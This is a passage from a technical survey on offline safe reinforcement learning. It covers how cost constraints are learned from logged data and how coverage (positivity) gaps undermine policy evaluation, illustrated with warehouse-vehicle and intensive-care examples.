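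Most of the improvement comes from the rule. With the program's labels but no dynamics model, FISOR's average cost was 1.27 and 7 of the 17 tasks were safe. Adding single-step simulations lowered the average cost to 0.60, but it was 0.87 with two-step simulations and 4.41 with five-step ones. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, while all five speed-limit tasks stayed below 0.5. This pattern is expected from the bound, since model error builds up with each simulated step.

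Xue and colleagues also prove that PROCO cannot make an algorithm's safety values less cautious on logged states, meaning that each value either does not fall or stays positive. This holds even if the dynamics model is wrong. But the proof covers only the estimated values, and the trained policy can still become less safe. On the Walker2d task, adding PROCO raised the cost of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08 and that of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83.

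### What experts choose not to do

If nobody can write down the rule, experts may reveal it by giving up reward, as the warehouse drivers may have done by going slowly in the aisles. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) build on this idea in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, needs expert demonstrations and a known reward function, but no unsafe records.

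KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, after whom mathematicians name the conditions that hold at the best point within a constraint. Let g(s, a) ≤ 0 mean that an action is allowed. Leaving aside the effect of an action on later states, the conditions are

∇r(s, a) = λ ∇g(s, a), with λ ≥ 0, g(s, a) ≤ 0 and λ g(s, a) = 0.

The symbol ∇ denotes the slope in every direction. If a small change would still increase the reward, then λ is positive and g must be 0, so the expert is exactly at the limit and the same change would cross it. On this reading, if a driver holds 0.8 m/s in an aisle where going faster would increase the reward, the limit there is 0.8 m/s. Where the reward has no slope, λ can be 0, and we can't infer a limit from the driver's choice.

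These conditions describe only the places where experts go. To learn about other places, Zhang and colleagues train a dynamics model on the demonstrations and use it to simulate alternatives. They take 24 consecutive expert steps, randomly alter the actions in 64 ways and predict the results. If an altered run earns more in the model than the expert's own actions would, counting an estimate of later reward, they train the constraint to treat the run as a violation. They prove that such a run must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the estimate of later reward are exact, because the expert could otherwise have done better by taking that run.

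Neither source of evidence worked well alone. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of transitions in a separate mixed dataset the learned constraint allowed. When trained only on simulated alternatives, the constraint rejected every transition on all five robot tasks. Training it only on the optimality conditions made it allow too many on four of the five. For an ant robot with a speed limit, the true share was 77%, but the constraint trained only on the optimality conditions allowed 99%. The combined method allowed 68%.

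The main comparison is with ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that Quan and colleagues published in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), ICSDICE looks for "superior distributions", which must violate the constraint in at least one state-action pair. Counterfactual KKT uses the same logic, but ICSDICE finds its evidence in recorded behavior that may include real violations. On the robot tasks, ICSDICE used 200,000 such transitions plus 50,000 from experts, while Counterfactual KKT learned its constraint from the expert data alone. The table gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode.

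| Robot and hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The improvement is large on three of the tasks, but the walker still breaks its limit in 7% of steps. The test also involved unsafe data, because both methods trained their final policies on the mixed dataset after filtering out transitions that the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

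At least 92% of the altered runs that the method kept violated the true constraints. This supports the method on these tasks, but the dynamics model generated the states, so the same actions might not have led to those states in reality. The violation rate in the mixed dataset was also already between 23% and 74%.

The assumption about experts is harder to defend outside a benchmark, because experts there do not simply maximize the reward that the learner uses. If the warehouse drivers slowed down from habit or to read the shelves, Counterfactual KKT would still treat the lost reward as evidence of a safety constraint and forbid a safe action. An expert who overlooks a better safe route causes the same mistake, since the proof requires a global optimum and the demonstrations may be only locally optimal. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that such errors make the learned constraint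 too strict. They tried to recover a boundary at −3.0 from a single demonstration per robot. Their estimate was −2.98 for the HalfCheetah but −2.05 for the ant, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well. The ant's estimate rules out nearly a full unit of permitted space.

Errors of this kind reduce reward. A more dangerous error can occur where the experts had no reason to go. If no orders came from the far end of the warehouse, driving fast there would not have moved more goods. The experts gave up no reward by avoiding it, so their avoidance is not evidence of a limit. If orders start coming from there later, pursuing reward will take a new policy into a region where the learned constraint is a guess.

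A wrong reward function can cause either error. Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict it, and violations rose on all five tasks. For the ant with limited joint speeds, they rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per episode, then fell to 67.0 when the network was also trained to match the reward's slopes. Predicting the reward accurately was not enough because the optimality conditions depend on how the reward changes.

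### Runs that people have rejected

*OSIL* fits the case where a log contains a few bad runs but no cost for each step. People identify a small number of trajectories as non-preferred, for example, recordings of drivers running red lights. The experiments use 50 of these per task, along with a much larger unlabeled set whose safety varies. For a rejected trajectory N and an unlabeled trajectory U, the cost model minimizes

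−log σ( C(N) − C(U) ),

where C is the learned total cost and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. This pushes the rejected trajectory's cost above the other's. Some unlabeled trajectories are just as dangerous, so some of the comparisons are wrong, and the method relies on rejected trajectories being worse on average. As with other comparisons of whole trajectories, the cost of a single step remains uncertain.

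On six simulated tasks, the resulting policies were about as safe as those of an algorithm given the true rewards and costs. The learned total cost matched the true total well on three tasks and partly on the other three. In the task that *OSIL* examines most closely, results worsened as the number of rejected trajectories fell from 50 to 5, and as the share of wrong labels rose to 50%.

This approach depends on the rejected runs including every important kind of unsafe behavior. *OSIL* warns that an agent may fail to avoid behaviors missing from these examples. If all 50 rejected warehouse runs show collisions with shelves, they don't teach the cost model to assign a high cost to passing close to a pedestrian. The model may also assign a high cost to an irrelevant feature, such as darkness if most of the rejected runs come from the night shift.

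The method can fail entirely if the examples are poorly chosen. In two navigation tasks, when the rejected trajectories had low reward as well as high cost, neither *OSIL* nor the methods it was compared with learned a safe policy. A run can have low reward for many harmless reasons, such as standing still or driving in circles, and 50 examples are too few to distinguish these runs from dangerous ones.

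Even with good examples, the final training step has no cost budget, so it sets no limit on how much true cost remains. It rewards the policy for imitating the unlabeled data and penalizes its learned cost, and the penalty weight grows when the policy's actions appear costlier than the logged ones. This moves the policy away from behavior that people rejected.

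## How can one test whether the log covers a single decision?

Before engineers rely on a cost estimate, they need to know which of the policy's decisions the log doesn't cover. Statisticians who study cause and effect have developed checks for this, mostly for treatments given to a patient once. The patient's recorded characteristics, called covariates, correspond to the state, and the treatment to the action.

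### Structural and practical failure

Overlap can fail for two reasons. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, calls a failure structural when some cases could never receive the action, for example because a medical condition rules out a drug. A failure is practical when the action was possible but is rare or absent in the data by chance. *Positivity* (2022) describes structural failure as a problem of identifiability, meaning that even an unlimited log would not determine the answer. Practical failure is a problem of estimability, which depends on the size of the log and how many different situations it must cover.

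Suppose a site rule forbids fast driving in the warehouse's 2 m aisles, and the drivers always obey it. The gap in coverage is then structural, meaning that collecting more data under the same rule would not fill it.

Suppose there is no such rule. In a log of 10,000 decisions, 2,000 take place in aisles, and the drivers go fast in two of those decisions without a near miss. The estimated cost of fast driving in an aisle is therefore 0. But if the true probability of a near miss is p, the probability of seeing none in two decisions is (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.78 for p. The target policy makes 20% of its decisions in aisles, so at this limit the aisles alone would add a cost of 0.16 per decision, about three times the budget.

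More data would help in this case, because 59 fast aisle decisions without a near miss would bring the upper limit below 0.05. At a rate of two fast decisions per 2,000 aisle decisions, collecting 59 would take about 59,000 aisle decisions, or a log of 295,000 decisions in total.

The log alone often can't show which kind of failure has occurred. If none of 2,000 aisle decisions is fast, the drivers' true probability of going fast could still be as high as 0.15%. Engineers have to find out how the drivers made their choices, for example by asking about site rules or checking whether the vehicles had speed limiters. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) notes that no statistical procedure can fix a structural failure, but techniques such as extrapolation may get around a chance one. Extrapolating a safety cost is still risky if the drivers were avoiding danger.

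### Action probabilities and weights

When there are only a few situations, a table like the one for the warehouse reveals any gap. Porter notes that such tables quickly become unwieldy when there are many covariates or continuous ones. In that case, analysts usually train a model to estimate the behavior policy's action probabilities β(a | s), which statisticians call propensity scores. A histogram of the estimates shows how many decisions have a probability close to zero. For the original warehouse log, the histogram would have a bar at 0 for the 2,000 aisle decisions and another at 0.3 for the 8,000 open-floor decisions.

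*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* uses a stricter overlap condition, which requires β(a | s) to exceed a small threshold ε, not just 0, for every action the target policy might take.

A histogram shows that a gap exists but not how much error it causes. It also depends on the model used to estimate the probabilities. For example, the 6 m corridor opened after the drivers produced the log, so the log contains no decisions there, but a smooth model of speed and width would probably still estimate at least a 30% chance of fast driving. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* warns about such points, where the estimated probability looks adequate but the state lies outside the support.

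Histograms can also miss a gap when an action has several components. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out that the data may cover each component well but not the combination. If the drivers carried light loads fast and heavy loads slowly, separate histograms of speed and load would show no gap, yet the log would have no record of a heavy load at high speed. When the components are strongly correlated, even a small change to one can make a policy choose combinations that the data doesn't cover.

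Another common check is to look for very large weights w. If the log has two fast aisle decisions in 10,000, each has a weight of 0.2 / 0.0002 = 1,000. A near miss in just one of them would raise the cost estimate by 0.1, twice the budget, so anyone who looked at the weights would see the problem. If the log had no fast aisle decisions, the largest weight would be only 3.3, from the open floor, so the log with less information would pass the check more easily. Porter describes how the variance of the estimate can fall while its bias rises rapidly as the records of an action go from few to none.

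The average weight is more useful here. Over a long log with full overlap, the weights average 1. In the original warehouse log, the average is 0.24 × 3.33 = 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the share of the target policy's decisions that the log doesn't cover. This check needs accurate action probabilities, and the average varies a lot by chance when a few weights are very large.

Analysts often cap large weights to make an estimate more stable. Porter tested this in a simulation with 1,000 records, action probabilities between 0.001 and 1, and a true effect of 1. Without a cap, the reweighted estimate was too high by 0.54 on average. A cap of 40 reduced its variance from 0.69 to 0.09 but doubled its bias to 1.08 and raised its mean squared error from 0.99 to 1.26.

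### Measuring the error by simulation

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, use a method called the parametric bootstrap to measure how much bias poor overlap causes. Porter's dissertation, which includes a version of the same study, gives the steps:

1. Train one model to predict the action from the covariates, and another to predict the outcome from the covariates and the action.
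2. Treat both models as the truth and simulate many logs of the original size. Take the covariates from the real log, the actions from the first model and the outcomes from the second.
3. Apply the estimator to every simulated log and average the results. Subtract the true answer in the simulated world, which follows from the outcome model.

The difference estimates the bias, which comes mostly from poor overlap because the models are correct by construction in the simulated world. Porter suggests treating the estimated bias as a warning if it is at least as large as the original estimate's standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion. The method tends to understate the true bias, since the models may be wrong in the real world. Porter advises against using the method to correct an estimate.

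The study's example uses data on 401 occasions when HIV patients started a new treatment that included the drug lopinavir. The question was whether two mutations in the virus made the drug less effective, so the presence of a mutation takes the place of the action. One mutation was present in 25% of cases and the other in 1%, or about four cases. The analysis adjusted for 35 covariates. The outcome was the change in viral load on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a factor of ten.

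| Mutation | Estimator | Effect | Standard error | Bootstrap estimate of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Reweighting | 0.66 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Common | Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Rare | Reweighting | 1.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Rare | Targeted maximum likelihood | 2.85 | 0.14 | −0.37 |

One of the bias estimates for the rare mutation is more than twice the standard error, which is a reason to look further, even though the effect is large and highly significant judged by the standard errors alone. When the researchers recalculated the standard errors by resampling the real records, they got 1.17 for reweighting and 2.77 for targeted maximum likelihood, which combines a model of the action with a model of the outcome. The data therefore provide almost no information about the rare mutation's effect, not even whether it is positive or negative.

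In Porter's simulation with action probabilities between 0.001 and 1, the bootstrap detected 78% of the bias in the reweighted estimate on average, and it gave a warning in all ten samples that Porter examined. In a harder test, with 200 records and a covariate that almost determined the action, it detected only 35% of the bias and would have missed the problem in some samples.

The bootstrap has a more basic weakness when a safety cost has a structural gap. It takes the "true answer" in the simulated world from the outcome model, which in the warehouse is the learned cost model. If that model underestimates the danger, the bootstrap underestimates the bias. Suppose the model predicts a near-miss probability of 0.02 for fast driving in an aisle, while the real probability is 0.5. The simulated logs contain no such driving, so the reweighted estimate omits it, and the bootstrap reports a bias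 of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. The real bias is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

### Geometry and readable rules

Other checks look only at where the data lie and don't use an outcome model. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) describes a test by King and Zeng, who in 2006 defined extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the data. The hull contains every point s that is a weighted average of data points s₁ to sₙ:

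s = Σ λᵢ sᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

Linear programming, a standard method, either finds such weights or proves that none exist. To check fast driving, engineers would apply the test to the states where drivers went fast.

A decision can pass the test even when the log has no records near it. For example, drivers might go fast at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. but never at noon, when people cross the floor. Driving fast at noon can still be inside the hull, because noon lies between those two times. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* notes that the hull can contain large empty areas, especially when the covariates are correlated or numerous, and suggests looking for regions of low density instead.

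The test can also give false alarms, because a state can be in the support but outside the hull. With 100 records and 100 independent continuous covariates, a new state from the same process falls outside the recorded range of at least one covariate about 86% of the time, which puts it outside the hull.

Unlike these checks, a decision tree can describe the gap in words. It splits the log with yes-or-no questions and shows how often drivers took the action in each group. In the warehouse, a split on whether the passage is narrower than 2.5 m could show that none of the 2,000 decisions in narrower passages was fast. A very small group may contain no fast decisions by chance. If drivers go fast 30% of the time, a group of five decisions has a 17% chance of containing no fast one. Most trees choose one question at a time, so they may miss a gap that appears only when two covariates are considered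 together.

*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* introduces OverRule, an algorithm that describes the covered region with short logical rules. It first learns to separate the records from points scattered evenly over the whole space, which gives a small region that contains nearly all the records. This step would exclude the new 6 m corridor. Within the small region, OverRule estimates the action probabilities, marks the records where they exceed the threshold and learns rules that approximate the marked set.

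The paper applies OverRule to patients who received opioids after surgery, comparing higher and lower doses. The rules placed 27% of patients in the region where both dose levels had adequate support, including those who had musculoskeletal surgery. Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules easy to interpret and mostly in line with what they expected. They could also question individual rules, which a histogram of probabilities would not have let them do. For example, they were puzzled that one rule for heart surgery excluded patients with urinary procedures, until they learned that hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures.

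Readable rules only approximate the covered group. In a test on job-training data, where that group was known almost exactly, OverRule wrongly included 15% of the people outside it and missed 9% of those inside. MaxBox, an older method that describes the region with a single box, wrongly included only 4% but missed 35%. For a safety cost, wrongly treating a case as covered is the more dangerous error, so MaxBox might be the better choice despite its lower overall accuracy.

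### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Many statistical guarantees require strict overlap, which for two actions means that each has probability at least some fixed η > 0 in every state. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this assumption is much stronger than it seems when there are many covariates.

Suppose that fast and slow decisions are equally common, and that each covariate is the answer to an independent yes-or-no question. The answer is yes in 60% of fast decisions and 40% of slow ones. With one covariate, the probability of fast driving is either 40% or 60%, so overlap is good. If we guess the speed from the majority of the answers, we are right 85% of the time with 25 covariates and 98% of the time with 101. Many covariates together can nearly determine the driver's choice even when each reveals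 little about it. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, no method can predict the action with accuracy above 1 − η, so η can be at most 0.02 with 101 covariates.

They also limit how much the covariates can differ between the two groups of decisions. When both actions are equally common, the average absolute difference in means over p covariates is at most

√( v ( 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ) / p ).

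Here v is the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix within a group, which measures how much the covariates vary together. The bound holds for either group. For independent covariates with a variance of 1, v = 1, and the limits are as follows.

| Number of covariates | Largest average difference, η = 0.1 | Largest average difference, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
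| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

If η stays fixed while the number of covariates grows, the limit approaches zero. Drivers must then make fast and slow decisions in nearly identical circumstances on average, which is unlikely if they choose their speed for good reasons. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the log, so collecting more records would not relax it.

The limit need not shrink if the covariates are highly correlated, because v can then grow as fast as p. A thousand sensors that all measure the width of the passage provide little more information than one. Strict overlap can also still hold if the choice of action depends on only a few of the covariates. If drivers consider only width and load when they choose a speed, overlap in width and load guarantees overlap in the full set of covariates.

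Leaving covariates out would make overlap look better, but it can make the cost estimate worse. Suppose people are walking on the open floor during 30% of the decisions there, and the drivers never go fast at those times. They go fast in 43% of the remaining decisions, so the overall rate of fast driving there is still 30%. Let the near-miss probability of fast driving be 0.01 on a clear floor and 0.20 with people present. If the log doesn't record people, overlap on the open floor looks good, and the estimated cost of fast driving there is 0.01. But a policy that always drives fast there would have a cost of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067.

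The presence of people is a confounder because it affects both the driver's choice and the risk. Recording it removes the bias that comes from comparing different circumstances, but also exposes a gap that was already there, since the log has no fast driving near people. Adding covariates therefore makes an unmeasured confounder less likely but also makes overlap less plausible.

Some covariates can be left out safely. If one crew gets a bonus for speed and another doesn't, knowing which crew is driving predicts speed very well. Dropping crew as a covariate would improve overlap without adding bias, provided the crews don't differ in any other way that affects the risk. One can't check this from the log if one crew always drives fast and the other always drives slowly.

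### Gaps that a learned representation hides

Engineers often train a neural network to compress a state into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and then check overlap in those numbers rather than in hand-picked covariates. This can be valid in principle. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that if the expected outcome of each action depends on the state only through a summary r(s), adjusting for r(s) is enough, and overlap may hold for r(s) when it fails for the full state.

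The network may merge states that differ in ways that matter for safety. Suppose it gives the warehouse's narrow aisles and open floor the same representation. The estimated probability of fast driving is then 24% everywhere. The largest weight is 4.2, the weights average exactly 1, and all the checks on the representation pass, but fast driving in an aisle would receive the cost estimated on the open floor.

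Training on logged costs may not keep the two situations separate, because merging them doesn't increase the error on the log if slow driving is equally safe in both. Engineers should therefore also check overlap in the original measurements, such as width, load and visibility.

Porter's harder simulation shows a related failure with ordinary covariates. An automatic selection procedure left out a covariate because it almost determined the action. This omission raised the bias of an estimator based on the outcome model from 0.13 to 0.21, when the true effect was 0.29. Yet the average bootstrap estimate of that bias fell from 0.04 to 0.02, because the simulated data no longer reflected the full problem. Forcing the estimated action probability into the outcome model raised the bootstrap estimate to 0.12, which would have been a much clearer warning.

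### What to do about a gap

One response is trimming, which removes cases with action probabilities too close to 0 or 1. In the warehouse, this would leave only the open floor. If fast driving there has a near-miss probability of 0.04, the trimmed estimate is below the budget of 0.05. But that estimate covers only the open floor, and the full policy exceeds the budget if the near-miss probability in the aisles is above 0.09.

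Trimming can also discard most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the best possible classifier predicts the action with accuracy A, the share of cases in which both actions have a probability of at least η is at most (1 − A)/η. With the 101 covariates above, A is 0.98, so requiring a probability of at least 0.1 leaves at most 20% of the cases. Porter adds that a smaller sample can create new gaps by chance. The remaining cases may also be hard to describe, according to Porter, when the cutoff depends on a score calculated from many covariates.

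Engineers can avoid that last problem by restricting the population with a rule stated in advance, such as "only floor at least 3 m wide". *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* traces structural failures to a poorly defined target population, perhaps one missing an exclusion criterion. A medical study can exclude patients who must not take a drug, but a warehouse vehicle still has to get through the narrower aisles. The restricted answer is therefore useful only if a person or another system takes over there.

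For a vehicle, it is often better to change the policy. Porter describes "realistic" rules, which use the intended action only where its estimated probability exceeds a threshold, such as 5%, and otherwise use an action with better support. Under such a rule, the vehicle would go fast on the open floor and slowly in the aisles. The log covers both kinds of decision, with weights of 3.3 and 1, so engineers can estimate the cost of the whole policy. They give up the time that faster driving in the aisles would have saved, and the estimate applies only if they deploy the changed policy.

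When there are more than two actions, a realistic rule can choose the action closest to the intended one that has enough support, such as the highest speed that drivers used in at least 5% of similar cases. Another version keeps the original decision-maker's choice when the intended action has too little support. An autonomous vehicle has no driver to make that choice, so it would need a model that imitates the drivers' choices.

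Petersen and colleagues see all these responses as moving away from the original question to get an answer that the data can support, and they recommend doing this systematically. In the version that Porter describes, analysts list increasingly restricted questions in advance and choose the one closest to the original whose bootstrap bias is below a set limit. For a learned safety cost, this procedure has the weakness described earlier. If the cost model predicts almost no danger in the aisles, the bootstrap bias may be too small to rule out the original policy. A required minimum number of real records doesn't depend on the cost model. For example, engineers could allow fast driving only in situations where the log contains at least 59 fast decisions, the smallest number that can bring the upper limit on the cost of fast driving below 0.05.

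## What happens to overlap over a long sequence of decisions?

A safety cost usually builds up over many decisions, and a log can cover each decision well but contain no run like those the target policy would produce. In the warehouse, 59 fast decisions in one kind of aisle are enough to estimate the risk of one such decision. They are much less useful for estimating the risk of a whole shift of fast driving, because early decisions affect where the vehicle is later and what traffic it meets.

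### Weights that multiply

Suppose each logged run has T decisions. To get the probability of a run, we multiply the probability of its starting state by the probabilities of every action and every next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. If we divide a run's probability under the target policy π by its probability under the behavior policy β, everything else cancels. The result is the trajectory importance weight,

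W = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ),

with one factor for each of the T decisions. Averaging W times the total cost over all n logged runs gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's cost. This requires overlap at every decision and no unmeasured confounders, but not a model of how the world responds.

Suppose the target policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, and the drivers pick that action half the time. Each matching decision multiplies the run's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and any other decision multiplies it by 0. A run of 20 decisions therefore has a nonzero weight only if all 20 match, which has probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A log of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimated cost is 0. If one run matches, its weight is about 1.05 million, and the estimate is 105 times the cost of that run.

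Overlap holds at every decision in this example, so the failure is practical rather than structural. A log would need about 3.1 million runs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one matching run. The table shows the expected number of matching runs in 10,000 for other rates of agreement.

| Agreement per decision | 5 decisions | 20 decisions | 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 313 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
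| 90% | 5,905 | 1,216 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 7,738 | 3,585 | 59 |
| 99% | 9,510 | 8,179 | 3,660 |

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. According to *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), this adds some bias but typically reduces the variance. If no run matches, the result is 0/0, which at least makes the failure visible. If only one run matches, the estimate is the cost of that run.

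The usual measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted runs whose average would vary as much as the weighted average, assuming the weights are unrelated to the costs. If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. Weights of 8, 1, 1 and 0 give an n_eff of 100/66, or about 1.5, because one run has 80% of the weight. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses n_eff/n to check for poor overlap.

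A target policy that acts partly at random keeps more runs, but its effective sample size still shrinks as runs get longer. Suppose the drivers choose between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy takes one of them 70% of the time. Each factor is 1.4 or 0.6, and its square averages 1.16. In a large log, n_eff is roughly n / 1.16ᵀ, so 10,000 runs of 20 decisions give an n_eff of about 510. With 100 decisions, a few runs would dominate the estimate.

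### What intensive care records show

Much of the evidence about long sequences comes from intensive care, where hospitals record many treatment decisions per patient and researchers can't simply try out a new policy. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a review of 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical data, and only three included a prospective trial in people.

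Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained a deterministic policy on 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 3,855.

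On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The formula above never gives a larger number, and it gives a smaller one when the nonzero weights are unequal. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer decisions that could fail to match. This selection can make a bad policy look good. In one of the weighted estimates, never treating anyone seemed to be the best policy, because the only patients who matched it were those clinicians had considered well enough to go without fluids or vasopressors.

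*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) handles runs of unequal length by normalizing the weights separately at each step, using only the runs that last that long. Short runs then no longer reduce the weight given to long ones, but this doesn't help if the log has no long runs that match the policy being evaluated.

Overlap can be poor after only two decisions if some actions are rare. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients with one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients. One of the six treatments went to 59% of patients and another to fewer than 2%.

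Many studies don't report whether they have this problem. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time. Of these, 54 (68%) never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported a check for violations. Smit and colleagues recommend larger datasets but warn that more patients may not increase the effective sample size, because clinicians may not have treated the extra patients as the target policy would.

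They also found that nine of the 26 reinforcement learning studies with real patient data relied entirely on the "U-curve" method, which plots mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given. If mortality is lowest where the two agree, researchers take this as evidence that the policy works. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.

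A policy can keep much more of the data if it departs from current practice only occasionally. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom clinicians had treated differently. They reduced 102,844 points in time to 19 such groups, which they call decision regions. Their policies give advice only in these regions and follow the clinicians' usual practice elsewhere, so most decisions don't add to the variation in the weights.

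Three policies, trained on different definitions of success, had effective sample sizes of 771, 785 and 705, compared with 1,000 for current practice. According to Zhang and colleagues, other recent attempts with the same data reached a few hundred at most. But their own method can't recommend a treatment that clinicians rarely tried, even if it would be better.

### Weighting states and actions instead of whole runs

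The trajectory weight discards a run after a single mismatch, even if the run later returns to states that the target policy would visit. The amount of data needed therefore grows exponentially, which Jiang and Xie call the "curse of horizon". They point out that this happens even when evaluating one deterministic policy from uniformly random actions, where a moderately large log should intuitively contain enough information.

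*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the product of per-step ratios by weighting states according to how often each policy visits them. The cost depends on how often the target policy visits each state-action pair, not on the path it took to get there, so the density ratio w(s, a) is enough to estimate it.

If actions don't affect later states in the earlier example of 10,000 runs of 20 decisions, the density ratio is 2 for every matching decision and 0 for the rest. About 100,000 of the 200,000 recorded decisions then count toward the estimate, although probably no complete run matches.

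Researchers can estimate w without multiplying along a run because visits have to balance. The target policy's visits to a state must equal its starts there plus its arrivals from other states. For every function f of the state, this means that

E_μ[ w(s, a) f(s) ] = (1 − γ) E[ f(s₀) ] + γ E_μ[ w(s, a) f(s′) ],

where E_μ is the average over the log, s₀ is a starting state and s′ is the next state. An algorithm looks for weights that satisfy this equation for many choices of f.

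The method requires the state to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next, which is doubtful for hospital records. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used the clusters as states. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

The log must also cover every state-action pair that the target policy visits. Even then, *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that large weights on rarely logged pairs make the estimate imprecise. If a state is reachable only through 20 particular actions in a row, its density ratio can be as large as the trajectory weight. The gain from using density ratios therefore depends on different histories leading to the same states.

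*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues) compared 33 evaluation methods on eight simulated tasks and found that no method was best on all of them. The density-ratio method did very well over long sequences when the task had a small table of states. It could do worse than other methods when the states were images, because its mathematical test functions were hard to choose.

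### When the density ratio has no upper limit

Many guarantees for density ratios assume strong overlap, which means that ω(s) = d(s) / μ(s) stays below some fixed number in every state. This assumption can fail even if the log covers every state. Suppose the warehouse vehicle queues jobs, and the long-run probability that k jobs are waiting is proportional to 0.5ᵏ under the drivers' policy and 0.8ᵏ under a busier target policy. Then ω = 0.4 × 1.6ᵏ, which is about 44 for ten waiting jobs and 4,800 for twenty.

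Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, require only that such large ratios be rare in the log. Weak overlap holds with parameter δ > 0 if there is a constant C such that

P_μ( ω(s)^(1+δ) ≥ x ) ≤ C / x for every x > 0.

A larger δ means extreme ratios are rarer. In the queue, δ is about 0.47. If the target policy were less busy, with 0.6ᵏ instead of 0.8ᵏ, δ would be about 2.8.

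Their truncated doubly robust estimator combines a cost critic Q̂ with estimated ratios ω̂. For one long run of T decisions, it estimates the cost per decision as

(1 − γ) E[ V̂(s₀) ] + (1/T) Σ min( ω̂(sₜ), τₜ ) × [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ) ] × [ cₜ + γ V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ].

V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions in state s. The first term is the critic's estimate. The last bracket measures the critic's error on a logged decision, and the weights adjust these errors to match how often the target policy visits each state. The errors average to zero if the critic is right, even when the ratios are wrong. If the ratios are right, the second term cancels the critic's mistakes, apart from a small bias from the cap τₜ. The cap stops a few extreme states from dominating the sum, and it rises as the log grows so that the bias disappears.

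If δ is above 1 and the critic and ratios are accurate enough, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as it does under strong overlap. If δ is below 1, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−2δ/(1+δ)). In the queue example, where δ is below 1, reducing the error to a hundredth takes about 1,300 times as much data, compared with 100 times for the less busy policy.

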